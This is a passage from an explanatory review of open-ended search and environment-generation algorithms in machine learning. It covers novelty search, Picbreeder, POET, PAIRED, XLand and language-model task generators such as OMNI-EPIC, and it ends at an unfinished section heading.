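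Woolley and Stanley then turned six Picbreeder images into objectives for the same algorithm. A fitness function replaced the human visitor, comparing each candidate with the target on individual pixels and on the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 networks each.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
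|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

Woolley and Stanley give two reasons to doubt that a poor measure of similarity caused the failures. When they supplied the right wiring for the simple pattern and left only its five connection weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate measure would make matters worse, because it would penalise the ancestors of the eye more heavily. For about seven generations, those ancestors looked nothing like an eye.

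This is good evidence that the algorithm discards the stepping stones when it selects for resemblance, but weaker evidence that a search without a target does better. The skull's lineage involved only about 1,110 images (74 × 15), while each failed run could test 4.5 million. But the smaller figure leaves out the other branches that people explored, and the skull wasn't a target chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They think evolutionary algorithms should be judged by whether they keep producing interesting things, since nature never repeats an organism either. That is a reasonable standard for an inventive process, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a search will reach a particular goal.

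Picbreeder also depended on human taste. People can spot a faint suggestion of a face and tend to like symmetry, so the site was not a self-contained system.

### Does the route change what a network learns?

Woolley and Stanley got bloated networks when their runs did succeed. They blamed the objective, which rewards any small change that brings part of the image closer to the target, even if the change fits poorly with everything else.

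Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made a similar comparison using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every connection weight in whichever direction reduces the error. They rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers with random weights and trained it to produce the same colour at every pixel. The two networks' skulls looked identical.

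This result is a problem for the strong form of Stanley's argument, because the skull was an explicit objective and the search reached it. Gradient descent used more information than Woolley and Stanley's algorithm. It calculated a correction for every weight from the errors at all the pixels, while their algorithm had a single score for each image. The wiring also mattered, since training failed on the original, irregular network. Whether an objective is deceptive therefore depends partly on the search method.

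Kumar and colleagues were more concerned with how the networks produced the skull. They drew each neuron's activity across the pixels as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network just distorted the image.

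They call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation, because the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the other a fractured entangled representation. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a single objective tends to produce the fractured kind, and that this could limit how well large models generalise, create and keep learning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms, saying that two representations can match on all the observed data but differ on what would happen if someone intervened.

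The proposed explanation is the order in which features were discovered. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, and a face appeared before the skull, so each new form inherited the regularities of the last. Training optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored finding symmetry first.

Kumar and colleagues studied only three Picbreeder images in depth, and they don't claim that gradient descent must always produce fractured representations. NEAT starts with small networks, which may also have helped Picbreeder avoid such representations. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of an objective mattered more, because Woolley and Stanley used NEAT with an objective and still got bloated networks. However, those runs succeeded only on the simpler images.

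The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it had no single procedure for addition. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues respond that a model may give correct answers and still have fractured internal representations. That is true, but it means correct answers can't count as evidence against the hypothesis.

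If the hypothesis is correct, unified networks should be easier to build on. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They retrained networks on one region of an image, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again, and measured the damage to the rest of the image. Over 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks forgot less than conventionally trained ones in all four tasks where the change suited their structure. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, every network forgot badly.

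The four suitable changes came from the Picbreeder networks, which could have given those networks an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce a skull with a smaller nose and another with a different open mouth. The Picbreeder network still forgot less after 120 cycles, though some other edited targets worked less well.

Networks can also learn more regular representations without an open-ended search. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley, trained one network to compress the internal activity of another, and penalised the other network when its activity was hard to compress. With this penalty, gradient descent produced much more regular representations of Picbreeder images. The penalty also helped a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to learn division modulo 97. The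 transformer typically reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that clever regularisation may be enough to steer gradient descent towards better representations. This is a significant concession, since the training still had a fixed target.

Ordinary training can also separate independent features without such help. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, but the networks' activity settled into about ten, with a separate subspace for each process. They analysed activity, not the effects of changing weights, and their data were artificially tidy, so their result is compatible with the fractured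 skull. But it makes a general tendency to entangle independent features less likely.

### How novelty search works

On Picbreeder, people decided what was interesting. Novelty search replaces them with a calculation, using novelty as a stand-in for interest, as Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* explains. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments it works like this:

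1. Create a population of small neural networks, each controlling a simulated robot.
2. Run each robot and record its behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where it stops.
3. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. Calculate the robot's novelty as its average distance from those neighbours.
5. Add the behaviour to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
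6. Breed from the most novel individuals and repeat.

The formula for novelty is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ<sub>*i*</sub>), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*,

where *x* is the new behaviour, μ<sub>*i*</sub> is its *i*th nearest neighbour, and dist is a measure of difference chosen by the experimenter. With *k* = 3, a behaviour at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its neighbours scores 2, and one at distances of 10, 11 and 12 scores 11. As more robots copy the second behaviour, its score falls towards zero. The archive discourages the population from drifting back to behaviours it has abandoned. The program checks for a solution only to know when to stop.

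Novelty search is narrower than trying everything, because many different networks produce the same behaviour, and walls or physics rule out many other behaviours. A walking robot can fall over in only a limited number of ways, and once the population has found them, a robot can do something new only by staying upright for longer. NEAT also starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

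### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two controls, one that selected the robots finishing closest to the goal and one that selected at random. All three used NEAT with the same settings. In the novelty runs, a robot's behaviour was its final position, and the difference between two behaviours was the squared distance between those positions. In the hard maze, dead ends lay close to the goal, and a robot had to explore places much further away before it could reach the goal.

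| Maze | Novelty search | Search by objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when searching for the goal. In the hard maze, searching for the goal did no better than selecting at random.

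A different objective would have made the hard maze easy. If the program had measured distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, moving away from a dead end would have counted as progress. Writing such a measure requires knowing the route, as Lehman and Stanley could point out, but they knew it because they drew the maze themselves. The experiment shows clearly what deception does to a search, but gives little evidence of how common deception is.

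The walking experiment is more persuasive because nobody built a trap into it. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk, and its network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the program selected for distance. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance got stuck on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. Rhythmic leg movement is useless at first if the robot still falls over, so selection for distance tends to remove it.

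### Is novelty any better as a guide?

The researcher has to decide what counts as a different behaviour, and a bad choice can ruin the search. When Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the hard maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Other changes did less harm. Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial, as a list of 400 numbers, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still worked.

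The experimenter therefore needs to know what kinds of difference matter, but not which ones lead to the goal. Choosing a good objective would require knowing more than this, but evolution in nature worked without even this knowledge.

The maze with missing walls is a more serious problem. Robots could wander out into empty space, where each slightly different direction counted as new, and they learned little about corridors. Lehman and Stanley point out that aiming for the goal did no better, but that doesn't solve the problem, because novelty search works when the possible behaviours are limited, while open-ended evolution needs a space of possibilities that never runs out. They suggested combining novelty with a minimal criterion, so that the search explores only behaviours that pass some test. Soros and Stanley later made such a criterion the first of their four conditions.

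Novelty could also be considered an objective, since the program maximises a number, and Lehman and Stanley write that NEAT solves the hard maze "when finding novel behavior is the objective". But a fixed objective always gives the same behaviour the same score, whereas a behaviour loses its novelty as similar ones accumulate. Novelty search therefore abandons only fixed objectives, so the title *Abandoning Objectives* overstates what the method does.

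Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. Their *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) more boldly suggests that fixed objectives may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. Large language models, initially trained only to predict text, have since achieved much more than this would lead us to expect. The narrower claim, that selecting for resemblance to a distant goal can prevent a search from reaching it, has better support.

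### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution it has already found. A robot that walks slightly more smoothly scores no higher unless its behaviour also counts as new. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiments in 2009, novelty search alone found solutions fastest, but combining novelty with fitness produced more precise ones.

Quality-diversity algorithms make this compromise by searching for many different kinds of solution and the best example of each. In MAP-Elites, the best known of these algorithms, the experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. For a two-legged robot, the features might be the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. With ten ranges for each foot, the grid has 100 cells.

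The program picks a stored gait at random, mutates it, tests the result and finds the cell where it belongs. It keeps the new gait if the cell is empty or the new gait is faster than the one already there. A slow hop never competes with a fast run, so it survives and may become the ancestor of a better gait in another cell.

Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve a large repertoire of gaits for a robot. When the robot was damaged, it could search the repertoire for a gait that still worked. Speed is an ordinary objective, but it does no obvious harm here because MAP-Elites compares each gait only with others of the same kind. This suggests that the trouble in the maze came more from ranking every candidate on one scale than from having an objective.

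### Why the giraffe needed the tree

A grid of 100 cells can hold only 100 kinds of gait, so once every cell is full, the program can improve the gaits but can't add another kind. Stanley, Lehman and Soros said in their 2017 essay for O'Reilly that novelty search and quality diversity are bound to stop producing anything interesting within days. A robot can keep finding new jittery ways to move almost forever, but there are only so many interesting ways to walk. In Taylor's terms, these methods produce exploratory novelty, which stays within a known space.

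Stanley, Lehman and Soros again use the giraffe to illustrate what is missing. Trees were a solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and as a side effect they created a new problem for animals of how to reach high leaves. An experimenter running MAP-Elites on a treeless plain would have had no reason to include feeding height in the grid. They conclude that a fully open-ended system must produce new problems as well as new solutions, and that each solution should be able to create further problems.

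This is a better diagnosis than deception, but it is incomplete. Deception explains why a search gets stuck on the way to a goal, but not why a search without a goal stops producing anything new. The essay describes a system in which mazes evolve together with the robots that solve them, an approach that POET later extended to obstacle courses. Stanley, Lehman and Soros imagine running it for a billion years and finding mazes the size of the solar system, with robots able to solve them. They admit it's unclear whether this would satisfy the field's most ambitious aims. It sounds a lot like the growing strings, with an endless supply of new problems that are all of the same kind.

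The essay doesn't offer a test for which problems are worth having. It suggests that the answer may depend on context, since bicycle gears are an impressive invention only in a world with hills and people who want to climb them.

Stanley nevertheless expects the problem to be solvable. The 2017 essay argues that evolution may be much simpler to write down than its products, such as the human brain, and expresses hope for a general algorithm that could work in architecture, music or medicine as well as in artificial worlds. *Why Open-Endedness Matters* likewise ends with the challenge of turning open-endedness into an algorithm. This hope is plausible but optimistic. Variation, heredity and selection are simple to write down, but on Earth they drew on a whole planet's chemistry, and nobody knows how much of that chemistry a program would have to supply.

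### Stanley's demand and Bedau's questions

In their 2000 list of problems, Bedau and colleagues called artificial life "foremost a scientific rather than an engineering endeavor" and put understanding ahead of applications. In the sixth problem, they ask what any open-ended evolution would have in common with life's, whereas Stanley asks for one process that works. A working algorithm would meet their preliminary challenge of unlocking the full potential of digital evolution. But a single success couldn't show which of its features were inevitable. Researchers would have to run the algorithm many times and change its rules to see what stayed the same.

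In their tenth problem, Bedau and colleagues ask for a theory of information in evolution. Their reasoning is similar to the example of the giraffe and the tree. They note that an organism's environment includes all the other organisms, so the information it must adapt to keeps building up as they evolve. Stanley wants a program that carries out this process rather than a theory of it.

The deeper disagreement is about adaptation, which Bedau's activity statistics measure. Lehman and Stanley knowingly leave adaptation out by defining open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. The statistics would make little sense if applied to Lehman and Stanley's permanent archive, because its members stay there by design, whether or not they are useful.

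Lehman and Stanley had a biological reason for playing down adaptation. Some biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, doubt that selection is the main cause of rising complexity. Gould argued that life began near the minimum complexity needed to reproduce, so random change was bound to raise the maximum. Yaeger's results in Polyworld fit this view, since complexity eventually rose further in the controls than under natural selection. Lehman and Stanley accept that there is no evidence that nature explicitly searches for novelty, but suggest that it does so passively, because new forms that can still reproduce are not eliminated and those that escape competition gain an advantage.

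The 2017 essay partly returns to Bedau's position. A tree creates an opportunity for the giraffe only because reaching the leaves helps an animal survive and reproduce. A system that generates its own problems therefore needs novelties that change what succeeds, and adding unusual behaviours to an archive doesn't change what succeeds.

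## How do algorithms that invent their own environments work?

The evolving mazes in the 2017 essay for O'Reilly came from an algorithm called minimal criterion coevolution. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of small neural networks that navigate them. A network can reproduce only if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze can reproduce only if at least one of the current networks solves it. The algorithm doesn't rank the members of either population by score or keep an archive of what earlier members did.

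Each population therefore serves as the test for the other. For example, a mutation might add a wall that blocks the usual route through a maze. The new maze survives if some network solves it, and that network's descendants then have one more maze on which they can qualify. A single run produced mazes with many different layouts, along with networks that could solve them. Brant later let the mazes expand without a fixed limit and used the same approach to evolve robots' bodies together with their controllers.

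Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, pointed out that the algorithm doesn't reward a network for improving its solution to a maze, and that it discards any maze no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training. Harder mazes therefore appear only when a mutation happens to make a maze more complicated but leaves it solvable. A network that solves one easy old maze reproduces as freely as one that solves the hardest, so although the populations may drift towards complexity, selection doesn't keep them complex.

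### How POET works

POET pairs every environment with an agent that trains in it. The environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and each agent is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

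A short list of numbers describes each course. It gives the range of heights for stumps, the range of widths for gaps, the height and number of any stairs, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats these operations:

1. Mutation: the program picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes altered copies of them, for example by making the tallest stumps 0.2 units taller.
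2. Filtering: it tests a walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones.
3. Optimisation: each walker trains on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly different versions of the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored best.
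4. Transfer: at regular intervals, the program tests every walker on all the other active courses, both as it is and after one step of training. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
5. Retirement: once the population of courses is full, each new one displaces the oldest.

The filter fixes the main fault of the maze system by allowing new courses that the walkers can't solve yet, as long as the courses are close enough to their current ability for training to help.

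Transfer can help a walker on an easy course as well as on a hard one. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on one knee. After 400 rounds, the program made a copy of the course with small stumps added. The walker on the new course started with the same gait and kept stumbling, but eventually learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, the program copied this upright walker back to the flat course, where it later scored 349. The original walker, left to train for 3,000 rounds without transfer, reached only 309 and never stood up, since nothing on flat ground required it to.

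### Could another method have crossed the same courses?

Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to train new walkers directly on them with the same optimisation method. The best score on any course was 39.6. Many walkers learned to move forward and then stop at the first serious obstacle, since this avoids the penalty for falling.

Wang and colleagues then tried a hand-made curriculum, a series of courses that started with flat ground and moved towards the target. Whenever the walker scored 200, the obstacles grew by the same small steps that POET uses. They graded each target by how many of three conditions it met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6 units, and roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often succeeded on targets that met one condition, but fell well short on those that met two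 or three.

The results suggest that the detours mattered, but the comparison favored POET. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, just as the skull was an image that Picbreeder's users had already found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The computing budgets were also only partly equal, because each curriculum got as much training as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, but POET had explored many other branches to find that line.

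Comparing POET with and without transfer is fairer, because both versions invent their own courses. In three runs without transfer, POET solved no course that met all three conditions, while the standard version solved at least one in every run. This is the best evidence that keeping many stepping stones and testing them in unexpected environments helps a search reach difficult solutions.

But transfers were less useful than they first appeared. About half of attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded, and the team later concluded that many of these successes were luck, since a walker's score varies from one trial to the next. Under a stricter rule, only 22 per cent succeeded, and the algorithm reached equally difficult courses with a fifth less computation.

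POET is limited by its list of obstacles. In the main experiment, only stumps, gaps and roughness vary. Stump heights go from 0 to 5 units in steps of 0.2, and gap widths from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.4, so each has 26 possible values and 351 possible ranges. That gives about 123,000 combinations of stump range and gap range, including many that no walker with this body could cross. Roughness varies continuously, which adds more courses but no new kind of obstacle.

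### What Enhanced POET changed

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network like the ones that draw Picbreeder's images. The network takes a position along the course and outputs the height of the ground there. Early networks produce flat or sloping ground. Mutation can add neurons and connections without limit, so in principle the networks can describe any landscape at any level of detail.

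The original POET measured novelty by comparing lists of obstacle settings, but the new landscapes have no such list, so Wang and colleagues compared landscapes by how they rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on one landscape. The program gives them values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If another landscape produces the same order, the distance between the two is zero, however different they look. If it reverses the order, the distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A landscape's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, as in novelty search.

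The measure uses no knowledge of stumps or gaps, so it could work just as well for mazes or driving. It also defines novelty better than most measures that researchers use in novelty search, because it counts a course as new only if the course changes which walkers do well. However, with the original obstacles, it needed 82 per cent more computation than the hand-designed measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

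To track progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that a run had created and solved. A course counts only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers produced so far, including archived ones, and if some walker later solves it. The count therefore excludes impossible courses and repeats of old ones that an earlier walker could already cross easily.

By this count, the original POET kept pace with Enhanced POET at first but levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when its runs ended at 60,000 rounds, although somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, not to a shortage of new ones. The comparison changed the terrain and the algorithm together, so it can't separate their effects. The terrain is the more likely cause of the difference, since the new novelty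 measure had only matched the old one when tested with the old obstacles.

The researchers also repeated the test against curricula, this time with a curriculum that changed flat ground into the target landscape in 50 small steps. Neither this curriculum nor direct training solved any of the courses from the last tenth of a run, even with a second, widely used learning algorithm.

The growing strings illustrate a weakness of the count. The total can keep rising even if each course is only a little rougher than the last, as long as each requires a little more skill. The curve therefore shows that walkers kept meeting challenges that were new to them, but not that the challenges were of new kinds. The landscapes are better evidence of variety. Some resemble old lava flows, and others have sheer drops where walkers learned to brace themselves before landing.

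### Choosing tasks by regret

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to earn rewards, turned to generating environments to solve a more practical problem. Someone who trains a warehouse robot in simulation can't list every way that objects might lie in a bin. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed unsupervised environment design, in which the developer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls one complete set of settings a level.

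The difficulty is choosing levels that teach the agent something. Random walls seldom form an interesting maze. An algorithm that looks for the levels where the agent scores worst will simply wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues used regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets:

regret = *U*(best agent) − *U*(student),

where *U* is the total reward on that level. Here are some invented scores for four levels of a maze game, in which reaching the goal sooner earns more.

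| Level | Best agent | Student | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Corridor with one bend | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that chose the level with the student's lowest score would pick the impossible one, so it chooses the level with the highest regret instead. That is the corridor, which the student handles badly but could learn. Once the student masters the corridor, the regret there falls to zero and the long maze becomes the best choice. Because quick solutions earn more, the algorithm tends to choose the easiest level that the student can't yet solve, so the tasks get harder as the student improves.

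Nobody knows the best possible score on a new level, so Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent, the rival, whose best score stands in for it. In their method, PAIRED, a generator builds a level, and the student and the rival each try it several times. The program estimates regret as the rival's best score minus the student's average. If the rival scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 and the student scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The generator and the rival learn to raise this number, while the student learns to lower it. The generator gains nothing from an impossible level, because both agents fail it.

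Dennis and colleagues proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the student's largest possible regret is as small as it can be. If success and failure are also clearly distinct and some strategy can solve every solvable level, the student will solve all of those levels. They note that this kind of training may not reach an equilibrium.

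The students then faced two hard mazes that people had designed and that neither agent had seen. Students trained with PAIRED solved the first in 40 per cent of trials and the second in 18 per cent. Students trained on the worst-case levels solved the first in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the second, and students trained on random levels solved neither. PAIRED's success rates are low, but its generator had no example mazes to learn from and learned to build maze-like walls only because they produced a gap between the two agents' scores.

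The experiment is weaker evidence about POET. Dennis and colleagues wanted to compare PAIRED with POET, but much of POET was specific to the walker, so they substituted a population of students and a population of generators that search for levels where the students score worst. This version lacked both POET's filter against impossible levels and its search for novelty. Its poor results show the value of avoiding impossible levels, which POET already did in a different way from PAIRED.

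### Better ways to pick a level

PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it places walls one at a time and gets feedback on the level's usefulness only at the end. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) calls this difficulty the Achilles' heel of the earlier methods. Prioritized Level Replay, a successor, has no trained generator. It samples levels at random, keeps those with high estimated regret, and returns to them for training. One estimate of regret is based on how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions, which suggests that the agent can still learn from the level.

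Random sampling works badly when levels have many parts, for the same reason that random guessing rarely finds the perfect 20-bit string. The solution in both cases is to make small changes and keep the ones that score well. A method called ACCEL does this by editing levels that have already proved useful. According to *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), it combines evolution with a version of level replay. Another successor, MAESTRO, chooses opponents along with levels, because a level that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another.

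Regret also has problems as a guide to choosing levels. Suppose two students both have a largest regret of 0.5, on a level that hardly ever occurs. On ordinary levels, one has no regret and the other has a regret of 0.4. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that minimising the largest regret gives no reason to prefer the better student. If neither student can improve on the rare level, a generator that selects only the level with the highest regret will also keep giving them that level.

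The estimates of regret may be a bigger weakness than the theory. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that common stand-ins for regret correlated with how often an agent succeeded rather than with its true regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Some researchers have therefore switched to a simpler score for tasks that end in success or failure. If an agent solves a level with probability *p*, the level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a level the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for one it solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score, which is close to what POET's filter did in 2019.

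### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried environment generation on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task, as first described in 2021, combined a landscape, objects, other players and a goal, such as holding a purple cube while staying out of an opponent's sight. Agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes. The program kept changing which tasks it used for training, and rejected those too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. The finished agents earned at least some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that the agents had never played.

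AdA, which followed in 2023, had to learn while it was being tested. Each task had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent got several tries at the same task and had to remember what happened in earlier ones, because its weights were fixed after training. It worked out unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did. Training on a larger pool of tasks and choosing tasks near the limit of the agent's ability both improved the results.

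This is impressive evidence that varied tasks produce adaptable agents, but it is weaker evidence of open-endedness. Designers supplied the objects and the kinds of goals and hidden rules, and the program recombined them. This fits the one-month limit that Hughes and colleagues put on AdA's novelty. AdA also loses what it has learned about one task's rules when the next task begins. Only its general skill at working out rules carries over, and that skill stops improving when training ends.

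### What still sets the ceiling?

All of these systems change some part of the environment and leave the rest as the programmer wrote it.

| System | What the algorithm can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion coevolution | The layout of the maze | Every problem is a maze |
| POET | The size of a few obstacles | The kinds of obstacle, their maximum size and the walker's body |
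| Enhanced POET | The shape of the ground | The physics, the walker's body and the size of its network |
| PAIRED and its successors | The settings the developer lists | The list of settings and the rules of the task |
| XLand and AdA | Combinations of landscapes, objects, goals and rules | The stock of parts and the simulator |

Stanley wants the space of problems itself to grow, but in unsupervised environment design it is deliberately fixed. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes methods for training an agent to be robust across a specified space of tasks. Once the student performs as well as possible on every solvable level, its regret is zero everywhere and the generator can't produce levels that would improve it further. This would satisfy a developer who wants a reliable robot, but POET's designers would regard it as stagnation. *SPADE* (2026), which trains agents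 in environments generated as executable programs, repeats the argument from Hughes and colleagues that systems plateau once they exhaust an environment's parameters.

Enhanced POET comes closer to what Stanley wants, because its landscapes have no maximum complexity. But while solving a course lets the program make mutated copies of it, the solution never becomes part of another walker's environment, unlike a planted body in Chromaria or a tree in the giraffe's world. Every new problem is also still a matter of walking across terrain, however intricate the terrain becomes.

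The agent can also limit the process. The walker cannot cross a gap wider than it can jump, whatever terrain the terrain network can generate. The walker's own network is also fixed in size, at about 2,800 weights. At 32 bits per weight, it can hold at most about 90,000 bits of useful information, by Zhu and Van Roy's measure. Walking over rough ground probably requires far less, so the walker's body and the physics are likely to become limits first. But a process meant to continue indefinitely would need agents that can grow, as those in Sharma's Genesis do.

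Bedau asked whether adaptive novelty keeps accumulating. Wang and colleagues found earlier attempts to measure open-endedness, including Bedau's, thought-provoking but unsatisfactory, so they devised their own count. It captures part of what Bedau was after, because a course adds to the total only when a walker acquires an ability that no earlier walker had. But the total never falls when an ability disappears. POET retires its oldest courses, however useful they are, and stores them in a permanent archive like the one used in novelty search.

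The activity statistics would need adjusting before anyone could apply them to POET. The programmer caps the number of active pairs, at 20 in the main POET experiments and 40 in Enhanced POET. If pairs were the components, this cap would bound diversity, and each pair's age would depend mostly on its place in the queue. It would make more sense to follow lineages of walkers as they spread from course to course and compare them with a neutral shadow in which the program chooses transfers at random. Lineages that repeatedly took over new courses in the real run, but not in the shadow, would be evidence that useful skills were accumulating.

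Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET's curve to flatten eventually, when there are no new courses their walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses and call the algorithm "arguably unbounded". They may be right, but their experiments don't separate the algorithm from its limits on population and network size. Following Channon's test of Geb, researchers could raise the number of active pairs, the size of the walkers' networks and the range of possible bodies, separately and together, and run each version until its curve flattens. If the plateau kept rising only when all three limits were raised, the obstacle courses would not be the only limit on the algorithm.

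## Do systems built on foundation models create novelty or borrow it?

In a space of problems wider than Enhanced POET's terrain, nearly every problem is impossible or pointless, so the search needs a way to pick out the rest. Researchers now use foundation models for this, which are large models trained on broad, mostly human-made data and reused for many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind. A language model can often predict which new tasks a person would find interesting, because its training text records what people thought worth writing down. It can also write program code, so a search can cover anything a computer can run instead of a few numerical settings.

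Programs used to be hard to evolve because a random change usually breaks them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Evolution through Large Models, a method from Lehman and colleagues in which a language model edits the program instead. These edits are much more likely than random changes to produce a working program. But unlike mutations in nature, they aren't blind, so part of what the search finds may have been in the model from the start.

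### Asking a model what is interesting

Methods that choose tasks by learnability can pick tasks that aren't worth learning. A robot that can kick a ball into a goal, for example, could practise from a thousand slightly different positions, and many of these tasks would be learnable but of little value. *OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune, tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. It then trains the agent on tasks that are both interesting and learnable. In a simple game resembling Minecraft, to which the researchers had added many dull tasks, this worked better than choosing tasks by learnability alone or at random.

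People still wrote the list of tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, dropped the list and had the language model write each task as Python code for a physics simulator. Each run starts with three task descriptions and repeats these steps:

1. Propose: the program picks a task from its archive, retrieves the most similar ones, and asks the model for a new task that is interesting and within reach. The examples include tasks that agents failed.
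2. Write the code: the model turns the description into code that builds the world, moves its parts, pays out rewards and ends the attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. Filter: a second request to the model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive. The program discards the task if the model finds it uninteresting.
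4. Train: a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task practises the new one by trial and error.
5. Judge: a separate piece of code, also written by the model, checks whether the agent succeeded.
6. Archive: the program stores a learned task as a success. It sends a failed one back for changes, such as a simpler world, and stores it as a failure if several attempts don't help.

In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both. Another agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the boxes. The design is close to POET's, but a language model replaces both random mutation and the numerical measure of novelty. POET could vary existing features, such as the width of a gap, but could not introduce a new kind of object, such as a lever.

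### How far did OMNI-EPIC get?

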